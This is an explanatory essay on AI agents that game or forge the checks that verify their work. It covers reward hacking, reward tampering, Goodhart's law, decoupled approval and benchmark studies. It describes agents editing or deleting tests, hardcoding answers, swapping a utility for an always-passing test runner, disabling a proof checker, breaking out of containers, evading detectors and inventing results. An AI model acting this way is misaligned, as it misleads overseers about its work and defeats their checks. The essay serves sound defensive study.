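# Verification an AI agent cannot forge: keeping witnesses, checks and gates out of its reach

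## What it means for a check to be out of the agent's reach

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files and call outside services. People seldom read every step it takes, so they rely on a check, which is any procedure that turns evidence about the agent's work into a verdict. A check can be a test suite, a scoring program, a second model acting as judge, or an audit by a person. An agent may be able to use its tools to interfere with the check, and if it can, a pass is weak evidence that it did the work.

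Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a function that miscounts the days between two dates. The tests are in the same folder as the function, and the agent can edit anything there. It could fix the function, change the tests to expect the wrong counts, or leave the bug in place and add special cases that return the right counts for the dates in the tests. The tests would pass in all three cases, so a developer who checks only whether they pass cannot tell which change the agent made.

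Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested nearly this situation. Agents built on eight models worked on programming problems with a test script and a file of test cases that they could open and edit. Nine of the problems had defective tests, which rejected valid answers or contained wrong data, so honest work often could not pass. In 85 of 360 runs on these problems, the agent took a shortcut, hardcoding answers in 50 runs and editing the test files in 35. On nine other problems, where the tests were correct, the rate was close to zero. These figures don't estimate how often agents cheat in everyday work, because Gomez screened fourteen models and kept only the eight that cheated in at least 8% of runs. They do show that current models find both shortcuts without anyone suggesting them.

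### From the work to its consequence

Evidence and a verdict come between the agent's work and its consequence. In the example, the function is the work, the printed test results are the evidence, green is the verdict, and the consequence is that the change goes into the product. A witness is any source of evidence about what the agent did, such as a log, a sensor or an observer. Here it is the program that runs the tests and prints the results. A gate is a check that an action or release must pass before it takes effect. If the company's systems block any change without a green result, the test suite is also a gate.

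*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) divides the path more finely for automated evaluations: setup, the agent's own phase, a handoff (the declared channel through which the work passes to the check), computing the outcome, collecting the score, and releasing logs and feedback. The finer division matters because even a correct scoring program will produce a misleading score if the agent has altered what the program reads.

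A check often determines a score. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring procedure, which people use to compare models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, each attempt earns a score called the reward, and training makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more frequent. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that developers of coding agents like to take the reward from a hidden test suite because it needs no human judgement and therefore scales. But this training strengthens any behaviour that passes the tests, including shortcuts. Scoring well by means the designers did not intend is usually called reward hacking.

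Evaluators commonly run the agent in a container, an isolated environment that has its own files and processes but shares the core of the host machine's operating system. The container keeps the agent away from the rest of the machine, but it doesn't protect a check that is inside it with the agent.

### Four forms of reach

Reach is the agent's ability to affect a verdict other than by doing the work. It comes in four forms.

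The most obvious way for an agent to reach a check is through write access, which lets it change the tests, the scoring program or the record of what happened. It can also leave the check itself alone and change something the check depends on. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that replaced an ordinary download utility. When the test setup later called that utility, the replacement installed a test runner that reported success whatever the state of the work.

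An agent can also read or predict a check's hidden data, meaning the expected answers, unreleased test cases and random seeds that the agent must not see. A test that draws its inputs from a guessable seed is no more secret than a published one.

A check that relies on a model or a person reading text is open to persuasion. Houlamy and colleagues recommend that people review the transcripts of agents' runs, but they would not let the result of a review overturn a verdict on its own. The agent is the author of its transcript, so it might word the transcript to deceive the monitor.

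Finally, a check is within the agent's reach if the agent is trained against it, even if the agent never interferes with it during a run. If verdicts feed into training, the model shifts towards whatever earns better verdicts, including misbehaviour that the check misses. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, built a detector that reads a model's internal activations for signs of reward hacking. They kept it out of training because capable models trained against such a detector can learn to disguise their activations.

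All four describe what an agent could do in a given set-up, but the check's verdict does not show whether the agent did it. In a data-matching task that Zheng and colleagues examined, one agent built a matching program from the records it had been given. Another found the answer labels on the public internet and copied them into the required format. Both submissions passed with the same score.

### The requirement stated formally

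W is the work the agent delivers through the handoff, A is everything else it does, H is the hidden data and V is the verdict. A check is out of the agent's reach when two conditions hold.

*Independence:* given the work, the verdict does not depend on the agent's other actions. For every w and h, and for any two courses of action a and a′,

V(w, a, h) = V(w, a′, h).

If the check itself uses chance, the probability of a pass must stay the same.

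*Secrecy:* the hidden data is unknown to the agent until the work is fixed. Let O stand for everything the agent has observed up to the handoff. Replacing the hidden data with other hidden data must leave those observations unchanged:

O(a, h) = O(a, h′).

An agent that solves the task will work out many of the expected answers. That is allowed, since it gets them from the task and not from H.

In the date function example, suppose two runs deliver the same faulty function, but the tests are rewritten in one of them. The function fails the original tests and passes the rewritten ones, so rewriting the tests breaks independence. Special-casing the test dates doesn't break independence, because the lines that recognise those dates are part of the delivered function, and anyone who delivered that function would get the same verdict. Secrecy fails, however, because the agent saw the dates and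 the expected counts before it wrote the code. Making the test files read-only would have prevented the rewriting but not the special-casing.

Both conditions have the form of what security researchers call noninterference. According to SRI, where researchers developed the theory, one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing it does can influence the outputs the other part later sees. Independence means that the agent's side actions cannot influence the verdict, and secrecy means that the hidden data cannot influence the agent. Purdue University's lecture slides, *Noninterference*, present the idea from a 1982 paper by Goguen and Meseguer.

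The line between W and A is awkward to draw for code, because grading code usually means running it. Houlamy and colleagues point out that the agent keeps acting through its code after the agent itself has stopped working. For example, submitted code could overwrite the test report while the tests run. If everything the code does counted as "the work", independence would hold trivially and protect nothing. So W has to mean only the outputs that the check requires, and every other effect of the code belongs to A. A comment in the code addressed to an AI judge also belongs to A.

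Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that got an invalid proof past a verifier it had no access to. The task was to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks each proof. The verifier ran in isolation and rebuilt the project from scratch with the agent's changes. Those changes included a setting that switched off the kernel's check, so the invalid proof received full marks. The agent sent this setting through the declared handoff, in a file that the evaluators had agreed to accept.

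If the system counts missing results as a pass, an agent can change the verdict by writing code that makes the check crash, hang or return garbage. A check should therefore fail closed, which means the system treats a crash, a timeout, malformed output or missing evidence as a failure.

The conditions describe one run. When verdicts are used in training, secrecy has to hold across all the runs. This is much harder, because each verdict reveals a little about the hidden data and about the mistakes the check tends to make.

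### Forging and gaming

Forging means producing a favourable verdict or record by interfering with the evidence or the check. Gaming a weak check means satisfying an intact check that requires too little, without doing the intended work. Rewriting the date tests is forging. The special-casing is also forging if the developer meant the tests to stay hidden, because the agent used a leak. If the developer showed them on purpose, neither condition fails, and the agent gamed a check that covers too few dates.

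Not all writers draw the line between forging and gaming in the same place. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) comes close to the distinction above, listing tampering with the evaluation machinery separately from overfitting to visible tests. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, separates "solution contamination", where a model gets hold of information that reveals the answer, from "grader gaming", where it exploits a gap in the scoring. Its examples of grader gaming include an agent that commented out assertions to make unit tests pass, which is forging in the sense used here. The distinction matters because moving or shielding a check protects it against forging but not against gaming, which requires a better check.

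Houlamy and colleagues encountered this problem with a grader that keeps the expected answers away from the agent's code, a kind of separation described in a later section. Their attacking agents found no way to bypass the framework itself, but in at least 34 of 180 tasks the original tests accepted work that did not solve the problem. One task was to count the tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in a dataset and write the number to a file. The test checked whether the right number appeared anywhere in the file, so one attacker submitted a file containing every number below ten million.

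Nobody forged anything there, but the test lacked semantic adequacy, the property that passing the check means the agent did the intended work. Zheng and colleagues list it as the last of seven integrity dimensions and the only one that their formal model records without enforcing, because facts about files and permissions cannot establish it. NIST, the standards agency that houses the Center, says that scoring must both capture the evaluator's intent and resist subversion. Goodhart's law describes how strong optimisation tends to find any gap between the score and that intent.

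### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

The second demand has a long history. Around 1970, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The usual defence was to put a barrier around the machine and its users, and clear all the users to the highest level. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for an expert panel that this could not stop what it called a malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who can write and run programs. Designers had assumed a benign environment, in which violations are accidents. Whatever its intentions, a coding agent is in the malicious user's position because it has an account and writes programs.

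The report proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. The panel pictured the list as a table with users and programs down the side and resources along the top. In the date example, the agent's entry under "tests" is *read, write*. Removing *write* prevents the forgery, and removing *read* prevents the special-casing.

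Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise all security built on it is lost.
- It must always be invoked. If the system suspends it for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

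The report then checked a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system, against the list. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that limit while most of the operating system ran on the program's behalf, so the mechanism was not always invoked. One could call the operating system itself the monitor, but it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely. As evidence that the system was not tamper-proof, Anderson cited only the number of successful break-ins. A test suite in a folder the agent can edit has similar weaknesses. The agent can change the suite and can often alter which tests run, and few people have read all the code of the underlying framework.

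Real systems make exceptions to their security rules, and those exceptions have to be trusted too. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, gave the example of a program that manages a shared printer. It must read files of every classification and delete them after printing, which the general rules forbid, so designers exempt it. Security then depends on the kernel (here, the protected core of the operating system) and every exempted program, so they all need verifying. Together they form the trusted computing base, the set of components whose failure would break the security guarantee. Everything outside the base can be hostile without breaking the guarantee, which is the reason to keep the base small.

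Rushby also discussed an encryption device that sits between a computer and a network. Its two halves have to exchange some data, so the useful question is which channels connect them, rather than whether they communicate. The same is true of an agent and its check. The agent has to submit its work somehow, and the aim is to make a single handoff the only channel between them.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) applies tamper resistance and the always-invoked rule to AI agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) also places the model itself outside the trusted computing base. It makes no assumptions about how well the model behaves and argues that the surrounding system should withstand the model as an operating system withstands a hostile program. It also acknowledges that a policy can be enforced without capturing what people wanted. This is the problem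 of semantic adequacy again, which remains after fifty years of security engineering.

### Out of whose reach

"Out of reach" always means out of reach of a stated attacker, given a stated trusted computing base. Anderson's method for building a secure system began with defining the threats it had to resist. The reference monitor relied on correct identification of users, guards and locks to protect the machine, and working hardware.

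Houlamy and colleagues explicitly assume an agent that knows everything about the grading except the hidden data and the random seed, and whose code can take over the environment in which the tests run. They trust the container software, the people who wrote the tasks and their own framework. They leave out bugs in the isolation software, leaks through hardware timing, and misuse of online services the agent has permission to use.

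Such exclusions are reasonable, but they limit the guarantee. Houlamy and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to break out of their container and gain full control of the underlying machine. They accept that such an exploit would defeat every boundary their framework sets up on ordinary containers. Whether a grader is out of reach therefore depends on whether the agent can break out of its container, and a more capable model may be able to do so even if the grader has not changed.

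Many benchmarks draw their tasks from public software, so a model may have seen the official fix during training. Gui counts reproducing a fix from memory as honest work, because the knowledge was already in the model when the run began, but counts retrieving it from the environment as cheating. That is a fair way to judge conduct, but a remembered fix still violates the secrecy condition, because the model knew the answer before its work was final. A pass that rests on such a fix is no evidence that the agent could have solved the problem.

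## Why effort moves from the work to the check

People usually choose a check because its verdict correlates with the quality of the work. That correlation can weaken once an agent, or the process that trains it, starts optimizing for a favorable verdict. Economists and statisticians studied this problem long before AI agents existed.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

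- **Regressional.** A score is the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest score also picks for lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. A developer who runs an agent a hundred times and keeps the top-scoring attempt has the same problem.
- **Extremal.** Optimisation pushes into a region where the old relationship fails. Some wind gauges read too low beyond their design limits, so in a severe storm the measured speed no longer predicts the damage.
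- **Causal.** Someone acts on a thing that merely accompanies the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers answers that tend to be long because they are informative. A scoring model may learn to reward length, and selecting on its scores then yields longer answers that are no better.
- **Adversarial.** Another party with its own aims exploits the measure. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legend, the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

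Putting a check out of reach helps with only part of this list. It stops people or agents from setting the measure directly, as when a teacher alters grades or an agent rewrites its tests, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. It does not prevent extremal failures, and regressional failures are unavoidable with any inexact measure. Keeping the check secret does stop the agent from retrying until it gets lucky, although the developer can still pick a lucky attempt. Putting the check out of reach would not have stopped the cobra breeders either, because they gamed a weak check by delivering real dead cobras through the proper channel.

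El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of errors, meaning how likely very large errors are, and that long tails favour harm. A forged pass can be a very large error, since it can give full marks to worthless work, which is a reason to deal with forging early.

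The 2022 scaling study left the adversarial variant out of its results because its models were too weak to attempt it, and warned that this could change. Gomez's experiment showed that by 2026 models were strong enough to attempt it.

### A model of where effort goes

In 1991 the economists Holmström and Milgrom proved that people with several tasks shift effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. A small model in the same spirit shows when an agent's effort leaves the work altogether. Let q be real work, g be effort spent on raising the score by other means (forging included), and m be the score earned per unit of g. The agent maximises

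q + m·g − (q + g)²/2.

The first two terms make up the score, and the last is the cost of effort, which depends only on total effort. One more unit of work adds 1 to the score and one more unit of gaming adds m, so the agent puts all its effort into gaming if m is greater than 1 and into work if m is less than 1.

If m is below 1, the agent chooses q = 1 and g = 0, and scores 1. If m is above 1, it chooses q = 0 and g = m, and scores m². At m = 1.5 the score is 2.25, so a developer who watches only the score sees it more than double even though the agent has stopped doing the work.

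In this model, putting a check out of reach means pushing m below 1. It need not reach zero, because an exploit that takes more effort than the work is not worth using. But m describes the best exploit available, so blocking one exploit only lowers m to the value of the next best. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that when Alibaba's Qwen Team blocked certain actions on GitHub, their agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

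The threshold also depends on the task. If honest work earns h per unit instead of 1, the agent compares m with h. If honest work cannot pass the task, h is zero, so any working exploit earns more than honest work. This fits Gomez's finding that cheating was common where the tests were defective and almost absent where they were correct.

The abrupt switch at m = 1 comes from assuming constant returns. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) assumes diminishing returns, which makes the shift gradual. In its model, the check covers K of the work's N qualities, where K < N. The developer values quality i at wᵢ, and the check rewards each quality it covers at rᵢ. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the check, rather than the developer's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent then acts as if a covered quality were worth λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ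 and an uncovered one only (1 − λ)wᵢ.

Suppose the developer cares equally about correct code and readable code, but the check rewards only correctness. With λ at 0.5 and every w and r at 1, the agent gives correctness a weight of 1 and readability a weight of 0.5. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent puts 80% of its effort into correctness and 20% into readability, where the developer would have wanted an even split.

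Wang and Huang also argue that tools make the problem worse, because each pair of tools that interact adds something new to check. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. If the effort put into checks grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities covered falls towards zero. The proof assumes that each quality takes at least some fixed amount of effort to check. One end-to-end test can exercise many combinations at once, so the result applies best to checks that developers build piece by piece.

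Wang and Huang conjecture that above some level of capability, agents move from gaming an evaluation to degrading it, but they offer only a partial analysis. In the simple model, m would then rise with capability while the check stays the same. *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team's study of rewards for coding agents, concludes from its experiments that no fixed reward function stays effective as the model improves, so developers have to keep improving the check as well.

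### Selection without intent

Training can shift an agent's effort from doing the work to passing the check, even if the agent does no planning.

Take a learner with two strategies, honest work and a cheat. It uses the cheat in 1% of attempts at first. The cheat always scores 1 and honest work averages 0.3. Under a rule known as exponential weights, each step multiplies a strategy's weight by e raised to the learning rate times its score, and the learner uses strategies in proportion to their weights. With a learning rate of 0.1, the odds of cheating after t steps are

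(0.01 / 0.99) · e^(0.1 × (1 − 0.3) × t).

The cheat makes up half of all attempts when t = ln(99) / 0.07, or about 66 steps, and 99% by step 132. Rarity gives little protection, because a cheat that starts a hundred times rarer, at 0.01%, still reaches half of all attempts by step 132.

The example assumes that every step updates both strategies by their average scores, that the cheat never fails, and that honest work never improves. Real training usually scores only the attempts the model makes, so a rare cheat spreads slowly at first and may never appear. If honest work averaged 0.9, the cheat would need about 460 steps to reach half. If a check caught the cheat four times in five and scored it zero, the cheat would average 0.2, less than honest work, and would die out. As in the effort model, an imperfect check is enough if it makes cheating less rewarding than honest work.

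Rogero describes a harmless case from OpenAI, which built a reward model to give its AI a "Nerdy" persona. The reward model happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models trained with it mentioned goblins more often, and the habit spread when OpenAI used some of their outputs to train further models. This could happen without any model wanting to exploit the reward.

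### Tampering with rewards and sensors

Agents that do plan raise a further problem, since they may look for ways to change the reward itself. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this with causal influence diagrams. A square stands for a decision by the agent, a diamond for the reward it maximises, and a circle for anything else. Arrows show what affects what. Three paths matter here:

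- action → state of the world → reward
- action → reward function → reward
- action → sensor → observation → reward

The developer wants the agent to earn reward along the first path. The second allows reward function tampering, such as editing the scoring program. The third allows tampering with the reward function's inputs, such as fooling a camera. The agent can gain reward by changing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from an action to the reward. The diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, but it cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible.

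Everitt and colleagues illustrate the second path with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function wrongly rewards rocks at first, and the user corrects it if the agent walks past. Two squares let the agent switch the value of rocks and of diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises reward sets both to +1 and collects everything.

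In the sensor version, the agent can stick fake pictures of diamonds onto its camera lens. Everitt and colleagues also imagine a self-driving car that finds a fault in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving. In both cases the reward function works as designed but receives false information.

An agent that relies on the same camera as its reward function loses its own view when it fakes the picture, which gives it some reason not to tamper with the camera. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent no longer has that reason. Giving a check separate witnesses therefore helps only if the agent cannot affect them.

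Everitt and colleagues prefer to remove the incentive, because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to find ways around most isolation or encryption. One remedy is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function, so that a plan to change the function later earns nothing extra. But if the agent takes into account that a corrected reward function would change its own later behaviour, it has a reason to avoid correction. In the grid example, such an agent avoids the user and gathers rocks, while an agent that ignores this effect lets the user correct it and gathers diamonds. The guarantee also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions.

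To reduce an agent's incentive to tamper with its sensors, a designer can base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on raw observations. But if the reward function incorrectly maps some of those beliefs to rewards, the agent can game it by entering those belief states.

### Would an advanced agent take over its reward?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent would interfere with how its reward is provided. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explained the argument with a magic box that displays exactly how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward.

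The agent has to learn from experience whether reward comes from the state of the world or from the number in front of the camera. Both hypotheses fit every observation as long as the camera sees the box. They predict different rewards only when something blocks or replaces the box's number, and then the reward follows the camera. An agent that works this out and plans for reward gets more of it by controlling the camera than by improving the world. Cohen and Hutter concluded in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival.

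The conclusion depends on the agent taking the camera hypothesis seriously, planning far enough ahead to act on it, and having actions that can affect the camera. Putting the check out of reach removes those actions, at least until the agent finds new ones.

The most disputed assumption is that training produces an agent that pursues reward. Reward shapes behaviour during training, but the finished model may have learned useful habits without any interest in reward, an objection the podcast's hosts also raise. Rogero cites contrary evidence from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. They gave OpenAI's o3 model different beliefs about what people wanted and what its grader rewarded. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and more so as training went on. This is evidence against the view that reward has no effect on a model's aims. However,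 favouring a grader is much less extreme than seizing the camera, and the selection example above holds whichever side is right.

### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, leave the agent able to corrupt its feedback and change the training so that doing so brings no benefit. At each step:

1. The agent observes the current situation.
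2. It draws two actions independently from the same policy (its rule for choosing actions). It will carry out one and only ask about the other.
3. It carries out the first action, which may corrupt the feedback channel.
4. A supervisor rates the second action, the query, and the rating comes back through the possibly corrupted channel.
5. Training makes the query more or less likely according to that rating. The action that the agent carried out gets no credit.

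Suppose the agent can either work or tamper. The supervisor rates working 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives. In ordinary training, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so the agent learns to tamper more. Now suppose the agent chooses the action it takes separately from the action it asks the supervisor to rate, and the action it takes is tampering with probability p. A query about working then earns 1 + 10p on average, and a query about tampering earns 10p. The query about working earns 1 more on average, whatever the value of p.

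The same holds in general. Write δ(s, k) for the supervisor's rating of query k in situation s, c for the corruption, and π(k | s) for the probability of the query. The expected training update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)].

The corruption does not favour any action over another, because it is independent of the query and so raises every rating by the same expected amount.

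The agent considers only its next rating, so the supervisor has to include an action's long-term consequences in that rating. This myopia already removes the agent's incentive to set up chances to tamper later.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. They stored the feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent could push or throw.

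| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval without decoupling, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval without decoupling, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
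| Reference agent with direct access to the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The reference agent gained nothing from moving the blocks, so its 6% is roughly the rate of accidental disturbance, and the better decoupled agent matched it. The detector had stopped 98% of the episodes of a tampering agent that it was not trained on. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes.

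These results are averages over only two training runs per method, and a program trained on the true reward supplied the approval. A human supervisor would have to rate actions that nobody carried out, which is harder than judging results. The proof also requires that corruption raise all ratings equally, so it fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the rating of queries about themselves. One example would be an agent altering the rating program to give high ratings to such alterations.

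### Gaming that remains when tampering stops

A reward that an agent cannot tamper with can still favour worse behaviour. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy (the measure in use) hackable if some change in behaviour raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

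The two-room proxy becomes hackable once the robot can choose its actions at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and earns a true reward of 1. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic nine times in ten, scores 0.9 but earns a true reward of 1.9, so the proxy ranks the worse behaviour higher. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over all policies that may use chance, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

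If the set of policies is finite, however, a useful unhackable proxy normally exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects the conditions of this theorem. Putting a check out of the agent's reach removes the policies that forge it, but the remaining policies are still far too varied for the theorem to apply.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never find the bad behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) suggests a looser definition, in which reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under some baseline policy, such as typical human driving. A coding agent that games a few tests but still writes better code than its predecessor would not count as reward hacking under this definition, which may be acceptable for a product but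 not for a benchmark.

Strategic classification, the study of how people respond to algorithms that judge them, distinguishes improvement from gaming. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019), a response is improvement if it changes what the algorithm is meant to predict, and gaming if it changes only the prediction. A pupil who learns algebra for an exam is improving, while one who memorises a leaked copy is gaming. To tell them apart, an examiner has to ask what the pupil's ability would have been without the studying or memorising. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) cites a proof that anyone who wants to reward improvement has to solve a causal problem of this kind.

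*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) objects that what an algorithm observes often can't be sorted this way, because the same visible change can have either kind of cause. The pass rate in the date example is such a case. To tell which cause was at work, the developer has to run the function on dates the agent has not seen.

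## How often AI agents game their checks

Published rates of cheating run from zero to 100%, and much of that spread comes from the tasks. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran four recent models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2) on two older benchmarks for reward hacking. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench but on at most 2% of those in EvilGenie. To interpret a rate, readers need to know what temptation the tasks offered and what the researchers counted as cheating.

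### Tests that honest work cannot pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) designed *ImpossibleBench* so that agents can pass its tests only by cheating. They took problems from LiveCodeBench (short programming puzzles) and SWE-bench (real bugs in public software projects) and had a language model change the tests to contradict the written task. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while the changed test passes only if the function rejects 7. The instructions told agents to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any flaw they found.

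GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. Claude models cheated mostly by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including special-casing. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped the editing but not the special-casing.

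### Held-back tests, judges and file checks

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems in a folder where they could read and edit the tests. On the 145 sound problems, which could be solved honestly, Codex with GPT-5 hardcoded answers once and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 did so three times. Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro never hardcoded answers on these problems, but it altered the test files once. The other nine problems had tests that rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. On those, Codex hardcoded answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. Gomez found the same contrast between sound and defective tests.

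These counts leave out what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions, which handle many test cases without solving the general problem. Claude Code submitted them on 20.7% of the sound problems, so counting them as cheating would raise its rate from about 2% to 23%.

Gabor and colleagues also compared three detectors:

- **Held-back tests.** The agents never saw up to ten test cases per problem. These caught some honest solutions that had missed an edge case, and let through three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions.
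- **Edit detection.** This flagged six runs in which Gemini had deleted the test script, although its solutions were correct.
- **An AI judge.** GPT-5 read the final code. On the sound problems it raised one false alarm and missed no case that the human reviewers had confirmed.

The judge did best, but the comparison included only twelve confirmed cases. The reviewers mostly read solutions that a detector had flagged, so they could have missed a cheat that none of the three detectors flagged.

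Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured results without trying to judge conduct. Their 30 tasks range from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Agents can see tests of each feature on its own, while hidden tests combine the same features. The "reward hacking gap" is the difference between the two pass rates,

Δ = s_visible − s_hidden.

Claude Code averaged a gap of about 43 percentage points, the gap an agent would have if it passed 98% of the visible tests and 55% of the hidden ones. Nearly all agents did well on the visible tests, but the worst gaps grew with the size of the program, from at most 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines to as much as 100 points on tasks over 25,000. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. But an agent that honestly tried to make the features work together and failed would also have a gap,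 so the gap measures how far the visible tests overstate the quality of the work, not whether the agent cheated.

### Logs and planted shortcuts

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested thirteen models on multi-step jobs that they could complete honestly, such as cleaning data or tracing a fault through server logs. A program checked the log of each run and flagged acts such as reading the grader's files, changing scoring code or inventing intermediate results. The gaming rate was 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 11.8% for OpenAI's o3, and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the highest of the thirteen. In one run, R1-Zero was supposed to train and test a model. It found that the submission checker never loaded the model, so it submitted an empty file with made-up accuracy figures.

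Thaman then hardened the environment by restricting file access, protecting the scoring code, checking each step and failing closed. Cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. No single measure cut cheating by more than 41.5%, so the result depended on combining them. This is good evidence that moving checks out of agents' reach works against the exploits they use now, though Thaman expects diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits.

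Roth and colleagues planted a shortcut in 89 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench. They put each task's reference solution and tests in a folder that the agent could open, and recorded every access. The log shows conclusively when an agent opened the files, but it doesn't record other kinds of cheating. Opening the files may not always have been cheating, since the folder's README, as printed in the paper, describes them without forbidding anyone to read them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, matched its solution to them, told the user so and offered to redo the work without them.

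*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Its judges classed 57.1% of submissions as reward hacking, but the rate was 82.5% on one type of task and 16.3% on another. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found that no agent cheated on a set of mathematics problems, while most runs on another benchmark were flagged. To cheat, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 usually wrote training data to match test items they had failed, while GPT models usually reran the same procedure with new random seeds and kept the highest score.

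In November 2026 Gui reported on a test in which cheating could not help. Nine models, none of them GPT models, worked on 20 hard tasks from Linux and two other large projects, in a sealed container that held no copy of the official fixes. Nearly every model still searched for the official fixes in the project's history, elsewhere on the disk or over the blocked network, though Claude Opus 4.8 did not. The results show which models searched at least once in three runs of a task, so they do not give a rate per run.

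Even Claude Opus 4.8's clean record may not carry over to other settings. Rogero reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had an AI auditor review 731 of the model's runs on the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution. The agent could find solutions in that setting, and Gui also counts routine browsing of a project's history as honest.

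### Whether abler models cheat more

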